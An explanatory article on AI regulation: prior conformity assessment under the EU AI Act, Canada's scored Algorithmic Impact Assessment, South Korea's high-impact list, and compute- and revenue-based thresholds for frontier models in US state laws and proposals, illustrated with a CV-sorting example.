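# Prior conformity assessment and impact-triggered audits for AI systems

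## What prior assessment and triggered audits are

Prior conformity assessment and impact-triggered audits are legal duties that some governments impose on AI systems or their developers once a system's likely impact passes a set threshold. A conformity assessment checks whether a product or system meets set legal requirements. It is "prior" when the developer must complete it before anyone sells or uses the system. In an independent audit, a party outside the developer conducts an examination against stated criteria and issues a written finding, often every year. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, relies mainly on prior assessment for the systems it treats most strictly. Illinois has chosen yearly audits for the largest developers of general-purpose models.

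Both kinds of regime have the same parts. The first is an impact threshold, which lawmakers have defined by a system's purpose, its score on a questionnaire, the number of people it reaches, the computing power used to train it, its developer's revenue, or a model's capabilities. Crossing the threshold creates a duty. A review body, meaning any public or private organisation that assesses, audits or tests AI systems under the regime, then compares the system or the company with written criteria and reaches a finding. The finding has a legal consequence, such as permission to sell or an order to fix a fault. A later change to the system, or a scheduled date, starts the process again.

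### A hiring system, step by step

A software company might write a program that learns from records of people employers hired in the past, then reads new CVs and ranks the candidates. A supermarket chain that buys it might interview only the top fifty people on each list. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider, the party that develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the supermarket chain is the deployer, the party that uses it professionally.

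The threshold here depends on how the system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses, which carry the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. The size of the software company doesn't affect that classification.

Most of the resulting duty falls on the provider, who must complete a conformity assessment before putting the program on the market. The criteria go back to the European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the policy paper that preceded the Act. They cover training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and robustness, and human oversight. For the CV sorter, this means checking whether the hiring records include enough women and enough people from ethnic minorities, whether anyone can reconstruct why the program ranked one candidate below another, whether the supermarket chain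 knows how often the ranking is wrong, and whether its recruiters can overrule it.

Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring system answers these questions itself and declares that the system complies. This procedure is called internal control. For some other systems, the provider must go to a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessments.

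Suppose the assessor finds that most of the past hires were men, and that the program ranks women lower than men with the same qualifications. (The Commission's White Paper gives a similar example of a system that serves women badly because its training data came mainly from men.) The provider must then fix the fault before selling the program, for instance by retraining it on better data. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) sets out the steps after a program passes, in order: the provider registers the system in an EU database, signs a declaration of conformity and brings the product to market, after which public authorities watch the market and deployers report serious incidents. An individual at the manufacturer or its authorised representative must sign the declaration, a short document with some legal weight, and state his or her function there, according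 to *EU Declaration of Conformity (EU DoC)*, a definition from the EU's railway agency, ERA.

Two years later the provider adds a module that scores video interviews. This is likely to count as a substantial modification, a change large enough to require a new assessment. The supermarket chain could also trigger a new assessment by substantially modifying the system itself. The law firm CMS explains that under EU product law, whoever substantially modifies a product takes on the duties of an original manufacturer, including the technical documentation and the declaration.

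Under a yearly audit, the company could start selling the same program at once. Some months later, an outside auditor would ask for the rankings the program had produced, compare them with the stated criteria and write a report. The auditor would see how the program treated real applicants at a supermarket chain, which nobody can see before a sale. But those applicants would already have received their rejections. Much of the choice between prior assessment and audit depends on how one weighs early protection against better evidence.

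In the European example, the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, with a new deadline of 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. The technical standards were not ready, and member states were late in designating authorities and assessment bodies.

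### Six procedures that are easy to confuse

Writers on AI policy use "assessment", "audit" and "certification" loosely. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, groups outside assessment, evaluation, auditing and verification of AI systems together as third-party assessment. The procedures are easier to tell apart by asking who carries them out, when, what they check the system against, and what happens if it fails than by their names. The answers below describe the usual form of each procedure, but individual laws differ.

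| Procedure | Who does it | When | Against what | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The organisation that builds or plans to use the system | Before use, with later updates | A list of possible harms to people and society | Usually no pass mark; a serious result can bring further duties |
| Testing | The developer or an outside laboratory | At any time | A measurable property, such as an error rate | A poor result, with no legal effect unless another procedure relies on it |
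| Conformity assessment | The provider or a notified body | Before sale or use, and again after a large change | Legal requirements, often by way of technical standards | No lawful sale until the provider fixes the fault |
| Certification | An outside body | Before sale, or whenever a company applies | A published standard or scheme | No certificate; this blocks sale only where a law makes the certificate compulsory |
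| Independent audit | A party outside the developer | Usually during use, often yearly | Stated criteria, which may include the company's own commitments | An adverse report, on which a regulator may act |
| Licensing | A public authority | Before the activity starts | Conditions in a statute, often with room for judgement | No licence, and so no lawful activity |

One procedure can also include others. The European Commission wrote in the White Paper that a prior conformity assessment could include testing, inspection or certification, so a single assessment of the CV sorter might include a laboratory test of its error rates and end in a certificate. An impact assessment often comes first, because its result determines whether the system has crossed the threshold.

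Licensing and conformity assessment can both keep a developer's product off the market, but they differ in who decides. A public authority grants a licence, whereas a conformity assessment may involve no authority before the sale, only the provider's signature or a private body's certificate. If a law forbids a company to use a system until an "audit" is complete, that audit works as a prior assessment, despite its name.

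### Why lawmakers use thresholds

Reviewing every AI system would waste most of the effort, since most systems pose limited or no risk, according to the Commission. Regulators also have too little time and money for their existing problems, and Fry attributes the spread of risk-based regulation in food safety, banking and other fields since the 1990s to this shortage. Sorting firms or products by risk lets an agency concentrate on a few of them. Industry tends to like this approach because the agency leaves the rest alone.

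The opposite policy is to review nothing in advance and rely on complaints and lawsuits. Victims then have to find the harm themselves, which AI makes difficult. The European Commission's White Paper gives the example of a self-driving car. An injured person who sues the manufacturer has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, and may not have access to the evidence. Someone rejected by the CV sorter is arguably worse off than an injured pedestrian, who at least knows about the injury. The applicant doesn't see anyone else's score and has no reason to suspect the software, because a bias against women shows up only across hundreds or thousands of rankings. The Commission's AI Act page also cites the difficulty of detecting such harm, with hiring decisions and applications for public benefits as examples.

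A threshold is a compromise between these policies. Someone with access to the data looks for faults in systems above the threshold, before or during use. Other systems are subject only to the ordinary law, and nobody pays for a review. A harmful system can still fall below the threshold, and a harmless one above it.

Fry objects more fundamentally that sorting systems by risk requires estimating how probable a harm is and how large it would be. For some AI technologies, Fry thinks neither can be calculated. The regulator's risk level is then closer to a judgement about whose interests matter most, and marginalised groups tend to lose out. Fry seems right about the method's limits, but a regulator with a finite budget would probably still have to rank systems somehow. Fry suggests adding other regulatory instruments to the model. Even if regulators drew the line correctly, assessment would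 still be difficult because, as the Center for Democracy and Technology points out, evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know remain notoriously hard to construct.

### From product safety to AI

Conformity assessment is much older than AI regulation and began as a way to free trade. In the early 1980s, European Community countries kept out one another's goods, often unintentionally, because their technical rules differed. *A new approach to technical harmonization and standards*, a Council of the European Union resolution of 7 May 1985, set out a remedy in which legislators would stop writing detailed technical laws for each product. They would set only the "essential requirements", mainly for safety, for broad families of goods and leave the details to European standards bodies. These standards, now called harmonised standards, were voluntary, but following them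 gave a manufacturer a presumption of conformity, which meant national authorities had to treat the product as meeting the requirements. Manufacturers who didn't follow the standards had to prove that their products met the requirements.

The Council accepted several kinds of proof, including a third party's certificate or test results and the manufacturer's own declaration. It generally barred member states from setting up their own controls on products before sale, with exceptions for special sectors. Instead, authorities were to spot-check products on the market. They could withdraw a dangerous product even if it had a certificate, and take action against whoever had issued the certificate or declaration. The CE marking on toys, machines and medical devices is part of this system. Manufacturers use it to claim that a product meets EU requirements.

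Self-assessment was part of the European model from the start, rather than a concession to software companies. But the 1985 text contains a reservation that matters for AI, which is that the Council wanted an attestation from an independent body where no standard existed or where an innovative manufacturer preferred its own criteria.

The idea of grading AI by its potential for harm has a separate origin. In October 2019 the Data Ethics Commission (2019), an expert group that the German government had set up a year earlier, proposed a pyramid of five levels of "criticality". An algorithmic system's level would depend on how likely harm was and how severe it would be. Severity covered the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the damage to society. Likelihood depended partly on the algorithm's role in the decision and whether anyone could reverse the effects.

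Systems at Level 1 have little or no potential for harm and need no special measures. At Level 2, which covers some potential for harm, operators would publish a risk assessment and face checks after the fact, including audits. Level 3 covers regular or significant potential for harm and could justify approval before use. Level 4, for serious potential for harm, adds closer supervision, possibly through a live interface that lets the regulator monitor the system continuously. Level 5 means a complete or partial ban. For Levels 3 and 4, the Data Ethics Commission recommended licensing or preliminary checks by supervisory institutions, which gave public authorities a larger role than they had under the 1985 model.

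Bitkom, Germany's digital trade association, objected to the pyramid in its response, *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020). It complained that the experts ascribed a potential for harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine, and predicted over-regulation and useless bureaucracy. The example is a poor one, because a system with negligible potential for harm sits at Level 1 and attracts no new duties. Still, somebody has to decide each system's level, and under the German criteria the same program could belong at different levels depending on who uses it and how. A CV sorter that gives one shopkeeper a second opinion is less critical than one that automatically rejects applicants for a country's biggest employer.

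The European Commission's White Paper of 19 February 2020 combined the two traditions. It cited the German proposal, a Danish data ethics seal and a voluntary certification scheme in Malta as signs that national rules might fragment the EU market. Instead of five levels, it suggested two categories, high-risk applications and all others. An application would normally be high-risk only if it was both in a sector where significant risks were to be expected, such as healthcare or transport, and used in a way that was likely to cause such risks. Appointment software in a hospital would meet the first condition but not the second. Recruitment and remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) were exceptions that would "always" be high-risk, whatever the sector.

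Critics found the line too blunt or too vague. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, asked for a more robust and nuanced classification in its formal opinion (EDPS, 2020). The think tank cep approved of sparing low-risk uses but thought the text didn't make clear when a risk was "significant".

For high-risk applications, the Commission called for an "objective, prior conformity assessment", which could include checks of the algorithms and the data sets behind them. It wanted to use existing mechanisms for assessing products, but it recognized that some requirements, such as the duty to inform users, are hard to check before sale. Systems that keep learning in use might also need repeated assessments over their lifetime. Prior assessment would therefore not replace later enforcement by national authorities.

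The White Paper did not specify who should do the assessing, but it mentioned notified bodies as a possibility and argued that independent assessment would increase trust. After the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the EU's data protection authorities argued in a joint opinion that third parties should always carry out the prior assessment of high-risk systems (EDPB and EDPS, 2021). The final Act does not require this for every high-risk system, and the maker of the CV sorter assesses its own product.

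## Thresholds based on use and effects on people

Before anyone can assess the CV sorter, someone has to decide whether it is above the impact threshold. In Canada, a federal department fills in a questionnaire about its system, and the score determines what else the department must do. The European Union lists uses in law, and a system intended for one of them is normally high-risk. Under both methods, the organisation that wants to sell or use the system classifies it first, and it has an interest in a low classification.

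### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's rules apply only to the federal government's own systems. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has been in effect since April 2019 and comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central agency that sets administrative rules for other departments. It covers any system that makes an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as the refusal of a work permit.

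Before putting such a system into use, the department must complete an online form called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The form has 65 questions that add risk points and 41 that add mitigation points, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (28 May 2026).

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
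| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| All risk areas | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| All mitigation areas | 41 | 77 |

The impact questions cover rights, health, economic interests and the environment, as well as how long an effect lasts and whether it is reversible. The data questions include personal information and security classification. Data can contribute slightly more points than impact, which is odd for a measure of effects on people. A system with the maximum score for both decision and impact, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 of the 169 points, or 36%, which would put it in the second-lowest of the four levels. Systems with grave effects probably score points in other areas too, but the level clearly depends on much besides the harm to the person.

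The risk points, as a percentage of 169, give the level. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%. Strong mitigation lowers the score. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% of the risk points. Below 80% it deducts nothing. With R for risk points and M for mitigation points:

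score = 0.85 × R ÷ 169 if M is at least 61.6; otherwise R ÷ 169

Suppose a department builds a system that decides claims for a disability benefit, and the system scores 98 risk points on the form, or 58%, which puts it in Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd reduces the 98 points to 83.3, which lowers the score to 49.3% and moves the system to Level II. The same deduction moves any system with a raw score from 51% to just under 59% from Level III to Level II. The deduction matters even more near the top of the scale, where a system with a raw score of 88% drops to 74.8% and leaves Level IV. A department could earn the deduction without consulting anyone, since the other measures are worth up to 67 points.

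The next table shows what such a move would change. The row on peer review follows the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other rows follow the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for an amendment it adopted in June 2025, so some details may have changed before adoption.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
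|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review, with publication before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Human role | System may decide alone; humans can override it | As Level I | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
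| Explanation | General, on a website | Individual reasons for each refusal as well | As Level II | As Level II |
| Analysis of effects by gender, age, disability and similar factors | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | Basic | Basic | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |

At Level II, the disability system could refuse a claim without any human looking at it. At Level III, a human would have to review the system's recommendation and make the final decision. Losing that duty is by far the largest effect of the 62nd mitigation point. The duty may become harder to meet as departments adopt AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that an institution using agents under the directive needs a way to apply such conditions to them.

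The department would also need approval from an assistant deputy minister rather than the deputy head, its most senior official. (Under the 2023 text, Level II systems needed no such approval.) Recurring technical training would no longer be required, and the notice to claimants would no longer have to direct them to the published explanation. But the department would still have to commission a peer review, analyse the effects on different groups and give reasons to each person it refuses.

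### Peer review in Canada

Peer review is the main outside check on a department's answers, and it starts at Level II. The reviewer may come from another government body, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a contractor, and normally needs at least five years of relevant experience. The guide suggests allowing one to three months.

The reviewer starts by comparing the department's answers with its documents to confirm the impact level. If the answers need correcting, the reviewer should pause the review until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. The rest of the review covers topics such as data quality, fairness, privacy, security and the model's development. The reviewer doesn't have to reproduce the system's outputs. The department must publish the report before launch. If security, privacy or intellectual property concerns prevent this, it may publish a plain-language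 summary and explain why.

A peer review has no pass mark. Reviewers separate major problems from minor ones, and the department can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons. The department also picks the reviewers and may pay them a fee, which the guide lists as a possible conflict of interest. This makes the procedure weaker than an independent audit against stated criteria. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework that adapts American risk-management guidance to Canada, includes an independent audit among the Level IV duties, but the directive's table of requirements lists peer reviewers instead.

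### The European Union's list of uses

Article 6 of the amended AI Act provides two routes into the high-risk category, neither of which uses a score. A marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), incorporates the changes of 8 July 2026.

One way a system can be high-risk is by being a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or being such a product itself, if those laws require a third party to assess the product. The 2026 amendment narrowed this criterion. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A product that needs third-party assessment only because of radio interference, for example, no longer makes its AI component high-risk.

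The other route to high-risk classification is Annex III, a list of uses. It covers biometrics and the seven areas that Fry lists: critical infrastructure, education and vocational training, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The annex names particular uses within each area, so a program that plans a factory canteen's menus isn't high-risk just because it's used in a workplace.

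A provider can still take a listed system out of the category. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption applies if the system is meant to do at least one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
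- improve the result of work that a human has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews the result;
- prepare for an assessment that the annex covers, for instance by translating an applicant's documents.

The exemption does not apply to a listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, where the term means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health or behaviour.

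The provider decides whether the exemption applies and doesn't need anyone's approval. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system, and hand over the documentation if a national authority asks for it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a list, but a system is "high-impact" only if it both operates in a listed area and may significantly affect, or endanger, human life, physical safety or basic rights. The areas include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loan decisions, public services and the evaluation of school pupils. The EU later abandoned a similar pair of conditions from the European Commission's 2020 White Paper.

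A listed system in Europe is in the category by default and its provider has to justify an exemption, whereas a Korean company has to decide whether its system's effects are serious enough for it to be included. The practical difference may be small because the company makes the initial judgement in both places. However, a Korean company that is unsure can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm the classification before launch. The European exemption doesn't require official confirmation before launch.

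### A tool that only ranks files

Many public agencies use software to choose which files an officer should look at first. The officer still decides every case, so the agency can plausibly say that the software makes no decisions.

Canada's directive applies even to systems that only support an officer's decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. But a system may score too low to get much scrutiny. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that prioritises employment insurance claims show 30 risk points and Level I, with no peer review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page once described an earlier version of the questionnaire with a maximum of 126 risk points. On that scale, 30 points is 24%, and a few more points would have brought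 in an outside expert to check the answers.

IRCC (2023), Canada's immigration department, gave a higher rating to an immigration tool that finds patterns in data and automates parts of the department's workflow. The tool received 52 risk points and 35 mitigation points, which put it at Level II without a deduction. On the version of the form with maximums of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points, those scores are 41% and 76%. Both tools leave room for human judgement, so the form can separate systems that a test based only on who decides would treat alike.

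Under the AI Act, whether the tool is high-risk depends on how it ranks the files. A program that puts the oldest claims first, or sets aside those with missing documents, performs a procedural task and could qualify for the exemption. A program that ranks claimants by their predicted honesty is profiling them, so it remains high-risk even though an officer makes the decision. The CV sorter also profiles people, so it doesn't qualify for the exemption either.

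The profiling rule seems to handle this case better. A ranking can settle the outcome without formally deciding anything. The supermarket chain that interviews only the top fifty applicants has in effect let the program reject everyone else. Whether a ranking "materially" influences a decision depends on how far down the list the recruiter reads. The software company may not know that, but it does know whether its program evaluates people.

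South Korea's definition is more open to interpretation. Hiring is on its list, but a company must still judge whether ranking applicants significantly affects their rights. A company that describes its tool as an aid to recruiters could reach a different answer from one that looks at who gets an interview.

### A minor decision made millions of times

Now take a program that handles five million requests a year for refunds of a $20 fee and wrongly refuses 1% of them. Its mistakes cost 50,000 people a total of $1 million. Nobody loses much, and the agency can correct any mistake by paying the refund.

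The program would probably score low if a Canadian department ran it. The questionnaire focuses on how serious and lasting the effect on a client is, and the Secretariat's description of the risk areas doesn't mention the number of people affected. The guidance does list service volume as a reason to review an assessment more often. But Level I has no outside reviewer who could notice that the refusals fall mostly on, for example, people with foreign bank accounts.

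The European list would also exclude a retailer's version of the program, no matter how many customers it served, because the list doesn't cover shop refunds. The European Commission must consider how widely companies use a type of system, and whether it can harm many people, when it amends the list in Annex III. So scale can affect which types of system are listed, but it doesn't determine whether an individual system is covered. The Korean test would probably exclude the program too, since a $20 refund has little effect on anyone's life, safety or basic rights.

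For a loss of $20 this may be the right result, because a full assessment could cost more than the errors. But few people complain about $20, so a consistent error against one group could go unnoticed for years. Some laws set thresholds by number of users to cover systems like this, though these also cover many harmless systems.

### Classifying one's own system

The Canadian form gives a department several ways to get a low score. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page for an earlier version states that users' answers stay on their own computers and that the government cannot see them. A project team can therefore try different answers, watch the level change and publish the version it prefers. The mitigation rule gives teams a reason to do this near a boundary between levels, where one point can decide whether a human must make the final decision.

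A second weakness affects even departments that answer in good faith. The current instructions tell them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. On a risk question, a team that hasn't investigated a possible harm can therefore get a lower score than a team that looked and found one. The Secretariat may ask for documentary evidence, but peer reviewers check answers only from Level II upwards, so a system mistakenly placed in Level I misses the review that might have found the mistake. Giving unknown answers the highest risk score, or sending a random sample of Level I forms to reviewers, would be an easy fix.

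The evidence of non-compliance concerns whether departments publish assessments at all. It does not show that they have manipulated their scores. By 2024, about five years after the directive took effect, departments had published only 18 assessments, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. The legal scholar Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments should be on the government's open data portal "and some are".

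Publication has continued since then. The immigration department released an assessment of a model for study permit extensions in November 2025 and modified it the following March, according to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. But nobody outside the government can easily calculate a compliance rate, because that requires a count of the systems the directive covers. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) reports more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. These include early research and experiments, and presumably many tools that make no decisions about anyone, so dividing 18 by 400 would be misleading.

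The register can also miss systems whose departments skipped the impact assessment. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* page, officials assembled the register from existing records, including the published assessments. Other records, such as answers to parliamentary questions, may reveal an unassessed system, but only by chance. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, criticise the register for favouring technical descriptions over the social setting in which officials use a system. They warn that it could become a "performative compliance exercise", in which people can see that a system exists but have no way to contest it.

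The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has recognised some of these problems. Its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed peer review and the timing of publication among its challenges, and the 2023 amendment required departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review before launch. The Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* records that outside groups also asked for open data on compliance during the review.

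The next review, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, went further and aimed to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve a report on each system and send it to the Secretariat before launch, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary. The current guidance for the questionnaire cites the subsection that the draft reserved for these reports, so the final directive seems to include the requirement. It may be too early to see results, since existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS*.

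The directive is enforced within government, and it allows the Treasury Board to take measures under Canada's Financial Administration Act against departments that ignore it. In *Directive*, Mabkhout cites it as an example of an instrument that guides officials but lacks truly binding legal status. A person refused by an unassessed system may therefore find it difficult to rely on the directive.

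European providers can influence how their systems are classified, because classification under Annex III depends on the intended purpose that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A company could describe a program that scores job applicants as a tool for "organising" applications and hope that no authority examines it. If the company claims the exemption, the Act requires it to register the system, so there is a record, but the company doesn't have to disclose its reasoning unless an authority requests it. Canadian departments must publish their results, so a journalist or a rejected applicant can at least dispute the answers.

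Honest providers also need guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026 with practical examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. According to a European Commission document on its 2026 review of the list, those guidelines were still in preparation. Until more European providers claim the exemption, the better evidence on self-classification comes from places such as New York City, where employers decide for themselves whether a rule on hiring tools applies to them.

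### Keeping the line up to date

A score is easier to revise than a statute. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes repeated changes to the questions and scoring method of Canada's assessment, which the officials responsible call a work in progress. The 126-point version had one question about the system itself, and it carried no points. The current version has nine, worth up to 17 points, and the total number of risk questions has risen from 51 to 65.

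Because the form is revised frequently, readers can't compare an old score with a new one unless they know which version produced each. The employment insurance tool's 30 points would be 18% of today's maximum, but the new form has different questions, so a department completing it might get a different total. Departments also have to complete the form again to find out whether a revision has changed a system's level.

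The European list changes more slowly. The Commission can add a use to Annex III only within an area already on the list, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the systems already there. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk if doing so doesn't lower the overall level of protection. It can also change the conditions for the exemption when it has concrete and reliable evidence. Addressing a harm outside the listed areas requires legislation, such as the 2026 amendment that banned systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. South Korea's government has more freedom, because it can add areas by presidential decree.

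Lists of uses also work badly for software without a fixed purpose. The same general-purpose model can rank job applicants and write code, and its developer may have intended neither use. A hiring product built on the model falls under Annex III, but a regulator has little reason under the list to examine the model before such a product exists. Partly for this reason, lawmakers have set separate thresholds for such models based on the computing power used to train them.

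## Thresholds based on computing power, company size and capability

A general-purpose model has no fixed use that a law could list, and before training nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. But the developer knows roughly how much computing power the training will take, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. That makes computing power a practical basis for a threshold. Some lawmakers have added a test of the company's size.

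The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Commission couldn't list precisely which capabilities and tasks make a model general-purpose. It settled instead on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. This figure combines model size and the amount of training data, and companies can estimate it fairly easily.

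*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, gives further reasons for basing thresholds on compute. Language models trained with more compute generally predict text better, a regularity known as a scaling law. A regulator can learn the amount of compute before a model is released, and cloud companies could help to check it without seeing the model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares most small companies.

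### Estimating training compute

For most large language models, a short formula is accurate enough:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens (the words and pieces of words it learns from). Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

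A model with 400 billion active parameters and 42 trillion training tokens comes out just above the threshold in the American laws:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.01 × 10^26

The word "active" matters because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 400 billion of them for each token gives the same result.

A developer can also estimate the number of operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the Commission uses a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second and assumes that chips achieve 50% of it. On those figures, 50,000 chips would take about 47 days to perform 10^26 operations.

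Both methods give approximations. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimated 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations with the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a more detailed calculation. The Commission accepts any method the provider believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 could therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, above the European threshold of 10^25, and still be within the permitted error.

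### The thresholds in law and in proposals

Europe has two compute thresholds. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. But a model that can only transcribe speech, for example, isn't general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 operations to train. The second threshold, 10^25 operations, is in the Act itself (European Commission, *Article 51*). Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk.

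The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page include the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

California, New York and Illinois set their compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and reserve the heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts revenue from the preceding calendar year, including that of affiliates.

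The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create three federal tiers. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill went to committee on 23 July 2026. Its compute threshold is 10^26 operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors. A copy of the bill dated 22 July misprints the figure as "10✖26". Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, proposed its own thresholds in June.

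| Law or proposal | Training compute | Company size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model with systemic risk | More than 10^25, or designation by the Commission | No test | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
| California, New York and Illinois, large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a frontier AI framework; in Illinois, also a yearly audit from 2028 |
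| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | More than 10^26 | No test | Publish a report on each new model, report safety incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also a frontier AI framework and a yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |
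| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 | More than $500 million in annual AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Test for catastrophic risks, publish risk reports, engage an outside evaluator |

The FRONTIER Act requires a company to meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $20 billion over three years and sold nothing would stay out of both upper tiers, however capable its models were. It would also fail the Illinois revenue test. Anthropic's proposal would cover it, because meeting either test is enough. A supermarket group with $60 billion in yearly sales that spent $300 million on training one model with more than 10^26 operations would be a large frontier developer in Illinois but not under the FRONTIER Act.

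Congressman Scott Franklin, who sponsored the bill with Jay Obernolte, defends the spending test in a statement from Obernolte's office as a way to leave smaller innovators alone. That reason concerns who can afford compliance, and a developer's small budget does not make its model safer. The exact figures are also somewhat arbitrary. PPC Land reported that an earlier Anthropic proposal set the revenue threshold at around $100 million. LawAI, a legal research institute, answers this kind of objection by arguing that governments set cutoffs on continuous quantities in every field, and that doing so helps keep rules narrow and proportionate.

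### Later training and inference

Compute is a proxy for risk only while using more of it is the main way to make models more dangerous. Several techniques weaken that link, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to favor the behavior that scored well. Erben and colleagues note that techniques applied after the main training run can greatly improve particular skills with comparatively little compute.

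Most of the texts count this later training. The AI Act's recital includes synthetic data and fine-tuning, and the Commission expects providers to keep a running total even after a model's release. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the computing power for all 100. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act add fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other significant modifications to the original run. Anthropic's proposal refers only to "training FLOP" (floating-point operations) and doesn't specify what the total includes.

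Counting later training toward a threshold only partly solves the problem, because a small amount of it can have a large effect on what a model can do. A developer could take a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, use another 5 × 10^24 to teach it to find software vulnerabilities, and remain below a threshold of 10^26.

The rules are looser still when a different company does the extra training. In Europe, that company takes on a provider's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third as much compute as the original training, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The American definitions don't make clear whether a company that modifies someone else's model must count the original developer's compute.

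None of the thresholds counts inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers. OpenAI's o1 was an early example of a model that performed better when it reasoned for longer before replying. A model's training compute is the same whether it works on a problem for ten seconds or ten hours, but the results may be very different.

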